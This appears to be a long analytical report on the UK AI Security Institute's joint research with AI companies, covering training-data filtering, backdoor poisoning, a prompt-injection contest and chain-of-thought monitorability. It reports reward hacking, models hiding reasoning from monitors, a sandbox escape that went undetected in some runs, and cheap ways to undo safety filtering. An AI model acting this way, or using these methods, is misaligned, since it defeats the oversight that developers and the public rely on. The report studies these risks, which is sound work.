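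O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, which offer four answers each, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The original test is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three other models scored between 50 and 55 per cent without seeing the questions. They therefore made two stricter versions. For one, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. For the other, they used 1,076 questions and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length, without ever showing it the four options together.

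The researchers checked for side effects using four standard tests of general ability. One was MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and the other three covered common sense and reading comprehension. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Dangerous knowledge, options shown | Dangerous knowledge, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
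| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but when the options were shown, the weak filter removed only half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. In its *Deep Ignorance* blog post, EleutherAI says the best filters brought scores close to chance, which fits the result with hidden options much better than the result with visible ones. Some of the remaining lead may come from clues in the answers, since models can learn tricks for multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject.

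Filtering barely reduced general ability. The weak filter's higher average score comes mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so that score is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

The filter's term list came from the same collection of papers that WMDP's creators used for their questions. This made the experiment favourable to the filter, which targeted what the test measures. A developer who wanted to remove another dangerous subject would first need a similarly good collection of examples.

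### Ten thousand steps of hostile training

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on WMDP's proxy papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest comparable attack they found in earlier work lasted 3,000 steps.

For comparison, they gave an unfiltered model a leading post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal processing. A small amount of hostile fine-tuning brought this model back to the unfiltered model's score. The filtered models' scores also rose, but still finished noticeably below the unfiltered model's. AISI later summarised the result in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, saying that filtering can be more than ten times as effective at resisting such attacks as defences added after training.

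When the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not rise. The many people who adapt open models for legitimate purposes could therefore remove a safeguard without meaning to.

EleutherAI calls the filtered models tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust, because it expects that enough good data would eventually overcome the filter. Stephen Casper of AISI made a stronger claim in the University of Oxford's announcement (2025), saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". His claim is too strong, since the models' scores did rise under attack.

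The hostile training used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands more. They think finding suitable text would be harder, and note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that sum covered the test questions as well as the papers, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort of assembling such a collection relates to the damage it can do.

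### Dangerous information in the prompt

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information someone gives it. To test this, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. Filtering had removed facts without affecting the models' ability to read and reason about a text. Models with search tools can find such texts themselves, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could run the same search without the model.

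The researchers responded by combining filtering with circuit breaking, which stopped models from using the abstracts. The combination also held up better against some other attacks, including prompts that contain worked examples. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information, probably because fine-tuning disables the circuit breaking and filtering can't stop a model from using information it is given.

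The same limit could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could train the model without the dangerous knowledge and give vetted scientists access to a database that supplies it.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the proxy papers with errors and added the results to the last phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit clues in the questions.

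Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of bad behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models from that project, one filtered and one unfiltered, with 1.7 billion parameters each. The filtered model resisted hostile fine-tuning only slightly better and was more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering can block precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. This is plausible, but small models from a different project are weak evidence for it.

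### Anthropic's own study

On 19 August 2025, a week after Oxford's announcement, Anthropic published its own filtering study, without AISI. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data.

They compared six ways of finding such text. The most accurate was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules and ask it to judge each document. This method had an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1, which combines the share of harmful documents found with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Running such a large model over all the training data would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier, which scored 0.94.

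They also tried using the small classifier first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check. To their surprise, this slightly raised the dangerous-knowledge score instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues had measured the filter's accuracy on documents written by AI models, and they suspect that real training text was too different from those documents. A filter that scores well on such a test may therefore still fail in pretraining.

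At the threshold they chose, the small classifier lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing gives 25 per cent, they describe this as a reduction of a third:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

The same calculation for the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* gives about 0.50 with the options shown and 0.84 with the options hidden. These figures do not show that EleutherAI and AISI had the better filter, because the tests covered different questions and Anthropic's unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to lose, scoring less than nine points above guessing. Model size could also matter, but Chen and colleagues describe theirs only as "medium". They found no significant loss on tests of general ability at this threshold.

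Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Anthropic's results as similar. The results support the finding that filtering can reduce dangerous knowledge with little loss of other abilities. They do not show whether filtered models resist tampering, because Chen and colleagues left attacks on their models to future work.

EleutherAI released 18 models, most with copies from intermediate points in training. The team also published its code but withheld the text it had filtered out. Anthropic published a blog post but not its models or data. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that companies could easily do this kind of research but keep their pretraining secret because of competition and concerns about copyright. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it had filtered hazardous biology from the training data of its open-weight model, but not how much it removed or what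 difference that made.

### Larger models and finer filters

No later filtering paper appears to have authors from both AISI and a frontier developer. AISI and the developers have continued this research separately, and it has also continued at universities.

The strongest confirmation came from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford and Alec Radford, an independent researcher. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to be ignorant of medicine, which served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens as well as whole documents from the training data, since a harmless document may contain a few revealing sentences.

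The researchers measured the effect by calculating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For their largest models, this was about 1/30 of the filtered model's compute when they had removed whole documents, and less than 1/7,000 when they had removed tokens. Both methods became more effective as models grew.

Rathi and Radford's tampering results are less favourable to document filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*. They compared filtering with a post-training method that makes a model "unlearn" a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, attackers needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token filtering as to undo unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* reported a far larger, tenfold advantage for document filtering. The studies do not contradict each other, because Rathi and Radford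 used smaller models, a different post-training method and a different measure of recovery, but the tenfold figure clearly depends on the set-up.

Another criticism, made in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), concerns accuracy. The paper points to the first-stage list's 44 per cent precision and the loss of more than 8 per cent of the training data. This criticism applies particularly to the strong filter. The *Deep Ignorance* team also trained a version with a less cautious classifier, which removed under 1 per cent of documents in the main phase. Still, a developer that trains on nearly all the useful text it can find may not want to discard any harmless text.

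One alternative is to keep the dangerous text but confine what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which the developer can remove before release. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and closely matched the results of filtering. One training run can then produce both a public version and a version for trusted users that keeps the removable parameters.

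### The price of undoing a filter

AISI's follow-up weakens the case for relying on filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, has twelve authors, of whom seven work at AISI and none at a frontier developer. The researchers studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models for research and usually release them openly, but someone could misuse them to design dangerous viruses.

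Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. As in Rathi and Radford's study, the effect grew with model size. But further training on the excluded proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, using less than $80 of processor time for the largest model. This cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

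Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and that the 10,000-step attack fully restores the filtered knowledge. EleutherAI reported that the filtered models were still behind at that point, so the cost may be higher, but even several times as much would be trivial compared with the cost of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the dangerous data. They released neither their models nor their fine-tuning code, because a way to reverse filtering cheaply is itself sensitive information.

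Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), who attacked the released *Deep Ignorance* models, posed an even more direct challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They start from the fact that different sets of parameters can produce exactly the same outputs. Two such versions of a model contain the same information, but one may learn new material much faster than the other. An attacker can choose the faster version, so any guaranteed minimum number of training steps has to hold for the fastest one. They prove that the absence of dangerous information cannot provide such a guarantee on its own. They also construct an artificial example that contains no information about the forbidden task but learns it in a single step.

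They changed how the strongly filtered model's parameters were represented without changing its outputs. After a short period of hostile training, its accuracy on the training questions was 69.3 per cent, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9 per cent. Without the change in representation, it reached 58.5 per cent. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering once attackers take this into account.

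Their results on new questions are more mixed. The filtered model rose from 45.3 to 54.0 per cent, while the unfiltered model scored 60.0 per cent. The change closed more than half of the gap, and the remaining difference is uncertain because each attack was run only three times. The attack was also much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, at 293 updates instead of 10,000 steps. Regardless of these numbers, a slow recovery in one test does not show that recovery must be slow.

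This also affects attempts to improve on filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining and added steps between the normal training steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model. Like O'Brien and colleagues, they measured resistance by how much further training an attacker needs, so the result should be tested against attackers who first change how the model is represented.

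## Who chose the research questions

AISI and EleutherAI could study data filtering without any developer's agreement. In a joint paper with a developer, either side may have proposed the question, and the published text does not always show which. The papers on the poisoning study and the prompt-injection contest record the question's origin in a contribution statement, which lists who did what.

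Publicly funded researchers came up with the idea for the poisoning study. Ed Chapman and Xander Davies "designed and conducted experiments that led to our core hypothesis", according to the contribution statement in the paper by Souly and colleagues. Chapman worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and Davies at AISI and the University of Oxford. Davies helped steer the research throughout and led the project with Robert Kirk, another AISI researcher. Anthropic's staff had most influence over the main test, in which the team trained models from scratch. Javier Rando designed and ran these experiments with advice from Nicholas Carlini and Erik Jones. The statement does not record who approached whom, or whether Anthropic's researchers changed the question before they joined.

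According to Dziemian and colleagues, Anthropic proposed the contest and made suggestions on its design and on the paper. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, commented on the scoring, the scenarios and the text. Meta advised on the scenarios and test environments, and OpenAI commented only on the paper. Gray Swan had already published the results of a public contest on attacking AI agents in 2025, in a paper whose authors included Davies, Kirk and Yarin Gal. That contest included indirect attacks on agents that use software tools. The new contest added coding and computer-use agents and required attackers to hide what they had done from the user. The contribution statement does not specify whether Anthropic proposed those additions.

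The debate paper's research question predates AISI. In 2018, while at OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the original proposal for supervising AI through debate, and he was still working on the idea at AISI seven years later.

### The case for reading a model's reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* advises companies on how to train and release their models, so its origin matters more than that of the other papers, but it has no contribution statement.

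A model's written reasoning can reveal things that its answer does not, because developers train the two differently. They train answers to look helpful and harmless, which can teach a model to omit incriminating material. With reasoning models, they have mostly rewarded the final result without rewarding or penalising the steps before it. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which models wrote "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in their training tasks, or explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. Written reasoning can also show that a model has recognised a safety test, in which case the result is less reliable.

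Even when a hard task forces a model to write out its reasoning, a monitor is useful only if the text is understandable. Models pick up the tendency to write understandably from human text in pretraining, and further training could weaken it.

Developers could damage this habit by accident, even if they never reward or punish the reasoning directly. The same parameters usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people may also alter the reasoning. If human raters can see the reasoning, it may influence the scores they give, which are then used in training. A reward for brevity might lead a model to skip important steps. Even careful use of a monitor carries a risk. If a developer uses one to find cheating and then repairs the training tasks that allowed it, the cheating that remains after many training runs will tend to be the sort that the monitor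 misses.

The authors therefore asked for better measurements. Researchers could test how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, or change part of the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. They could also count how often a monitor catches an agent that misbehaves in a simulated environment.

The recommendations leave developers a lot of room for judgement. Companies may stop publishing monitorability results if the tests prove to have no value for safety. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, or it could accept a small loss in exchange for a dramatic improvement in the model's behaviour. It might also choose a new design whose reasoning nobody can read, provided that it explains the decision in the system card.

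The paper sets no minimum score and warns against firm promises to preserve readable reasoning in its present form. Such promises would rule out training the reasoning directly, which might turn out to make models safer. This is a fair scientific point, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to avoid commitments.

### Forty-one authors

The authors' employers, as the first page gives them, were:

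| Employer | Authors | Leading roles |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 | Senior author: Rohin Shah |
| AISI | 6 | First author: Tomek Korbak |
| OpenAI | 6 | Senior author: Bowen Baker |
| Anthropic | 5 | Senior author: Vlad Mikulik |
| Apollo Research | 2 | First author: Mikita Balesni |
| Redwood Research | 2 | |
| Meta, Amazon | 1 each | |
| METR, Center for AI Safety, AI Futures Project, Truthful AI, University of Montreal, Scale AI, Magic | 1 each | |

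In machine learning, first authors usually do most of the writing and senior authors supervise. By that convention, a government researcher and a researcher from Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote most of the paper, and three company employees supervised. The convention is only a rough guide to who did the work, and an even rougher one to who had the idea. The paper also names four "expert endorsers": Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, and John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who worked at younger AI companies.

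Earlier publications show that AISI and OpenAI were both interested in the subject before the position paper, so neither can have got the question from the other through it. In March 2025, nine researchers published OpenAI's experiments on monitoring its models' reasoning, and five of them later signed the position paper. AISI set out its plans in *Our Research Agenda*, which the government released on 6 May, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). AISI planned "opaque reasoning evaluations" to find out where monitoring of written reasoning may fail, and wanted to prepare for models whose reasoning is sparse or impossible to interpret. The position paper followed ten weeks later, on 15 July.

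### An agenda for companies, or a standard by them?

The position paper can be read as government staff setting an agenda for the companies. AISI was open about this aim. It says in its research agenda that it turns findings into "best practices, standards, and protocols" and tries to unite developers around them. The paper fits that plan, with a government employee as first author and advice addressed to developers.

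At least one company has since studied the questions it raised. In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, on how different stages of model development affect the readability of reasoning. The paper does not prove that AISI influenced OpenAI, which had worked on the subject before. It also shows that AISI and the developers are not clearly separate groups, since Korbak, who co-wrote it, had left AISI for OpenAI and, by the time of publication, had apparently left OpenAI as well.

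The opposite reading is that the companies were helping to write a standard they would later have to meet. Most of the authors worked for them, and the recommendations leave every important decision to them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's body, has given much the same advice. In an issue brief, it suggests that a developer might give up a slight gain in capability that would make a model's reasoning much harder to read, but adds that other considerations may override this. The companies' researchers may have persuaded their employers, or the advice may have asked for little that the companies would have resisted.

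OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model performed better than its predecessors but was also better at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The day before the release, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies, responded in *Red Alert* (2026) to a news report that OpenAI was trying a technique that would make its models reveal less of their reasoning. He quoted the position paper to criticise OpenAI.

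Six OpenAI employees had signed that paper, so Marcus could hold the company to a concern its own researchers had put in writing. But releasing a less monitorable model does not by itself go against the paper's recommendations. OpenAI only had to weigh the loss of monitorability and report it. A standard that a company can meet this way looks more like one written by companies than by a government that wanted to restrain them.

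Researchers at AISI, METR and Redwood Research, none of which sells AI models, also signed "Chain of Thought Monitorability", so its lack of a strict threshold does not mean that the company authors weakened a stricter draft. As the paper acknowledges, nobody knew in July 2025 how much monitorability was enough for safety, so a strict threshold would have been arbitrary.

By late 2026, AISI planned to work out good practice with developers rather than impose requirements on them. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out this plan and says that the resulting practice "could later inform formal technical standards". The companies will therefore help to write any standards that come out of this work. AISI has no legal power over developers, so it could hardly proceed in any other way, but this approach also lets a developer influence a proposal long before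 it becomes a rule.

### The agreement with Google DeepMind

On 11 December 2025, AISI and Google DeepMind agreed a memorandum of understanding that extended their relationship to shared research and publications. Google DeepMind had let AISI test its models since 2023. Each organisation announced the agreement on its own website, and the two accounts differ.

AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* names monitoring models' written reasoning and studying AI's effects on the economy as two initial areas of research. Isaac and Larter, writing for the company, add the social and emotional effects of AI. They use the term "socioaffective misalignment" for cases where a model follows its instructions correctly but acts against the user's wellbeing. An example would be a chatbot that keeps a lonely person company as requested but makes that person more isolated.

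The difference may be trivial, since AISI presents its two areas as a starting point. AISI's research agenda also touches on the third topic, with studies of the one-sided emotional bonds that people form with chatbots. Google DeepMind describes the topic as a continuation of its own earlier research and so may have suggested it, but neither account confirms this.

The company also gives more detail about the economic research. The partners would simulate real work tasks in different settings, have experts score and validate them, and then sort them by features such as complexity to help predict how AI will affect employment.

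Both announcements cite the monitorability paper as evidence that the organisations had worked together. Isaac and Larter describe it as work their "teams" had done with AISI, and AISI calls it "our collaboration earlier this year". The institutions took credit for the paper even though its authors had noted that they spoke only for themselves.

It is unclear what research the agreement has produced. The debate paper, revised in July 2026, has authors from Google DeepMind, but its first version came out six months before the agreement. AISI's two main reports on monitorability in 2026 are not joint papers, although monitoring was the first topic on both lists. Other papers may be unfinished, or may have been published without mention of the agreement.

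### The same question without company co-authors

The earlier of those reports, *Loss of Oversight*, came out in May 2026. In it, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined how AI systems might become harder to test, monitor and investigate. The 25 experts they interviewed included staff at frontier developers, but Taylor and colleagues describe the report as the product of two AISI teams.

The second report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), was published on 2 December. It concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's page lists eight authors without their employers. Four of them, Jordan Taylor, Thomas Read, Ed Fage and Joseph Bloom, had also written the May report, and Bloom was among the AISI staff who co-wrote the 2025 position paper. AISI published the report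 under its own name and mentions no company as a partner, so the report is very probably AISI's own work.

The new report tests an assumption behind the position paper, that models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous best was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and the results may not carry over to tasks such as planning a cyber attack. Still, monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals less when the model can do more of its reasoning without writing.

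AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test measures whether models can do this when asked, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

In another experiment, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64 per cent of runs. It escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the runs in which it did try, or about 16 per cent of all runs. Earlier models escaped undetected in less than 15 per cent of their attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still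 considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

OpenAI had come to a similar conclusion three weeks earlier, using two closely related measures: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it controls what it writes. It found that lower perplexity after pretraining and some design changes went with better reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could give a model more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

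These separate results are more convincing than a single joint paper would have been. OpenAI had a commercial reason to play down the problem, and AISI's experiments did not depend on OpenAI's. The two groups had ties, since each included people who had signed the 2025 paper, but they ran different tests and found the same trend.

AISI calls monitorability a priority in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and bases its findings on pre-release tests of models. For this research, AISI needed access to the companies' models more than it needed their researchers as co-authors.

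### What the joint papers leave out

According to its research agenda, AISI chooses subjects by looking for risks that could cause severe, widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced models make worse, and solutions that a government-backed body is best placed to deliver. The agenda lists six areas of risk, along with research on safeguards. The four joint papers cover only part of this range.

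| Area of AISI's agenda | Joint paper |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | None |
| Dual-use science, such as biology that could help to make weapons | None |
| Criminal misuse | None |
| Autonomous systems that escape human control | Monitorability paper |
| Effects on society and the economy | None |
| Manipulation of and influence over people | None |
| Safeguards against attacks and misuse | Poisoning study, prompt-injection contest |

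The debate paper fits these categories less neatly, but it is closest to the work on autonomous systems because it deals with supervising very capable systems. The contest involved computer security, but it tested attacks on AI agents, whereas the agenda's work on cyber misuse concerns people who use AI to attack others.

All four papers are about keeping models under the control of their developers and users, which AISI and the companies both want. In the poisoning study and the contest, the adversary is an outsider who harms the company as well as its customers. None of the papers covers whether a company's product manipulates its users for commercial ends, although AISI's agenda includes that question. They also don't cover how a company's success might damage the labour market.

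The pattern has possible explanations other than the companies refusing to study uncomfortable subjects. AISI withholds some research because it is sensitive, and its agenda contains no details of its work on dual-use science. Its researchers study how AI influences people mainly through experiments with volunteers, which they can run on models that are already available. In June 2026, for example, AISI released *RealityTest*, a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Four papers are also a small sample, and joint research on the economy and on users' wellbeing may still come out of the agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

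Readers cannot tell from the published papers who chose the research questions, because these are only the projects that both sides agreed to begin, finish and release. If a company turned down a proposal, or AISI never made one because it expected a refusal, the public record would look the same. A list of rejected proposals would help distinguish these cases, but neither AISI nor the companies appear to publish one.

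The agenda contains one project that would need the companies' help. AISI wanted to work with developers and the police to analyse records of how people use AI systems and learn what criminals ask for. None of the four joint papers uses such records.

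## Whose computers, models and data the work used

The joint papers published so far relied on resources that are easier to get than a company's records of how people use its models, which AISI can study only if the company shares them. The poisoning study, for example, had four sets of experiments on models from four sources, and only the main set seems to have run on Anthropic's computers.

### Where each experiment ran

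Anthropic's Javier Rando ran the main experiment, and Alexandra Souly, the first author, designed and ran most of the others.

| Experiment | Model and its maker | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor, 72 models | New models, trained from scratch | Not named, probably Anthropic's |
| Switch to German, in pretraining | Pythia 6.9B, EleutherAI | Baskerville, University of Birmingham |
| Harmful answers, in fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, Meta | Not named, possibly Isambard-AI, University of Bristol |
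| Both of these backdoors, in fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI | OpenAI's, through its public service |

Souly and colleagues do not name the machines that trained the 72 models, and neither does Anthropic in its own account of the study. Anthropic employees ran the experiment, which suggests that the company owned or rented the machines. The acknowledgements are consistent with this but do not prove it. The team thanks the operators of two publicly funded machines, Baskerville and Isambard-AI. It says that it used Baskerville for the Pythia models but does not connect Isambard-AI to any experiment. Some of the 72 models could therefore have been trained on Isambard-AI, although the team more likely used it for the Llama fine-tuning. A later version of the paper might have settled the question, but in August 2026 the Oxford research group's page for the study still listed only the preprint.

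The Pythia experiments depended at least as much on EleutherAI as on Baskerville. Along with saved copies of the model, EleutherAI had published the state of the optimiser, the part of the training program that stores running averages of recent adjustments and uses them to set the next ones. With both, a researcher can resume training almost as if it had never stopped. In one test, the team took a copy already trained on 142,000 batches of text and trained it on only ten more. The team kept the original batch size by splitting each batch into a different number of pieces to suit its own hardware.

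Most of the data was public or came from models that anyone could use. The team made poisoned text for Pythia by taking documents from the Pile, EleutherAI's public collection, inserting the trigger and replacing the next 300 tokens with a machine translation into German. For the fine-tuning experiments, the team started with a public set of harmful questions and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write more. It collected refusals from Llama and harmful answers from a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards it had bypassed, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check both.

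The main experiment probably also used at least some public text, since the poisoned document Anthropic published as an example opens with a passage from the Pile.

OpenAI supplied the model and the fine-tuning service for this study but was not a partner in it. Any customer could use the service, so the team needed no agreement between OpenAI and AISI. If OpenAI withdraws the model, though, nobody can repeat the experiment.

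### What the 72 models cost

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into the model's prediction, and about four more go into working out how to adjust the parameter. This gives a common rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For one of the largest models in the study, that is

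6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (2.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.0 × 10²² operations.

At the standard 20 tokens per parameter, D equals 20P and the rule becomes 120 × P², so a model twice as large takes four times as much compute to train. The table applies the rule to all 72 models, including the extra runs in which the two smaller sizes were trained on half or double the standard amount of text.

| Parameters | Operations in one standard run | Runs | Operations in all runs | Share of total |
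|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 27 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.5% |
| 2 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 27 | 1.5 × 10²² | 6.0% |
| 7 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 9 | 5.3 × 10²² | 21.0% |
| 13 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | 9 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 72.5% |
| All | | 72 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 100% |

The nine largest models used nearly three quarters of the compute, while the 54 models of the two smaller sizes used less than 7 per cent.

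These figures are probably too low. They leave out pilot runs, failed runs and the team's periodic tests during training. O'Brien and colleagues used a factor of 8.32 instead of 6 to estimate the compute for their own models, which would make the total here 3.5 × 10²³.

Converting operations into hours requires an assumption about speed. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 processors, and each can in theory carry out about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used for training. Real training runs are slower because processors wait for data and for one another. If they reach 40 per cent of the theoretical speed, or about 400 trillion operations a second, each processor performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The 72 models would then need

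(2.52 × 10²³) / (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 175,000 processor-hours.

The whole of Isambard-AI could do this in about 32 hours. At 50 per cent of its theoretical speed it would take 26 hours, and at 30 per cent it would take 43.

### Could the government have trained them alone?

Once Isambard-AI was complete, Britain had enough public computing for the experiment. No research team gets the whole machine, but a tenth of it could have done the work in about two weeks. Renting similar processors at an assumed $3 an hour each would have cost about $525,000, less than 1 per cent of AISI's annual budget.

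Timing may have been a bigger obstacle. Isambard-AI opened in full only in July 2025, three months before the paper came out. Its first phase had 168 processors and, with no other users, would have taken about six weeks to train the full set of models. Baskerville is smaller and older. If it has roughly 200 Nvidia A100 processors, each running at about 125 trillion operations a second, it would have needed nearly four months for the full set, or about eight days for the 54 smaller models. Souly and colleagues do not give the dates of the main experiment, so it is unclear which public machines were ready when it began.

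The engineering also didn't require a frontier developer. EleutherAI trained Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, almost as large as the largest models in the poisoning study. Anthropic's staff added experience with this kind of experiment. Rando and Carlini had both worked on the 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues on planting backdoors during pretraining.

AISI could probably have produced the same 72 models without Anthropic, but later and with more effort. That would not be true of a study using much larger models. A model of 130 billion parameters, ten times the size of the largest in the study, would take 100 times as much compute to train at 20 tokens per parameter. One run would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 11 days, and nine runs would take more than three months. The main question the study left open is whether a few hundred documents can still plant a backdoor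 in a model of that size, and a company with far more processors is much better placed to answer it.

### Computing behind the other papers

The filtering study, which used donated, rented and public processors, shows how much pretraining AISI could take part in without a frontier developer. By the same rule of thumb, training one of its models took 2.3 × 10²² operations, slightly more than a 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning study, because the model was about half as large but was trained on more than twice as much text. The team trained at least three versions from scratch with different filtering, including one with no filtering. Together these took about a quarter as much compute as all 72 poisoned models.

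Limited compute still affected the design. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one could answer half the questions in the original test of dangerous biology, then used the rest of their compute for filtering experiments. They did not try to match the best models of similar size.

The filter needed less than 1 per cent as many operations as one training run, but it took roughly an eighth as much processor time. The filtering ran for about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. One training run would take around 22,000 processor-hours, based on the team's own estimate of its compute and the speed assumed above for Isambard-AI. The processors may have been idle for much of the filtering, because searching for listed terms does not need this kind of processor, but a developer who rents them pays by the hour whether or not they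 are idle. The processor time per model falls if several models are trained on the same filtered text.

The prompt-injection contest needed no training. If each of its 272,000 attempts used 20,000 tokens, the total would have been about 5.4 billion tokens, which would have cost around $54,000 at an assumed $10 per million. It was harder to find several hundred people willing to attack the models and to get competing companies to allow their models in the same contest. The position paper on written reasoning and joint theoretical work such as the debate paper need almost no compute.

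### What money cannot replace

Processors are the easiest of a company's resources for AISI to get elsewhere. It can rent them or use public ones, and it can also download open models and public text.

Engineering knowledge is harder to obtain. AISI can hire people who have worked at the companies, as it did for several of its leadership posts, but their knowledge of how to train the newest models goes out of date, and they may not be free to share all of it. On a joint paper, AISI gets help from people who still do this work every day. That help saved time in the poisoning study, and it might be essential for a study of how current frontier models acquire some behaviour.

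However much funding researchers have, only the developer can give them an unreleased model, a version with the safeguards switched off, records of what users asked, or copies of a frontier model saved partway through training. The Pythia experiments show how useful such copies are. A researcher who wants to know when a model's written reasoning becomes harder to monitor needs copies like these from a current frontier model. In November 2026, OpenAI could examine how different training stages affected its own models, but an outsider would need the company's permission to do the same.

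### The interruption of September 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the US government showed it could also affect this kind of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access to new models after 17 days. That is also the time between two newspaper reports, and AISI probably lacked some models for longer.

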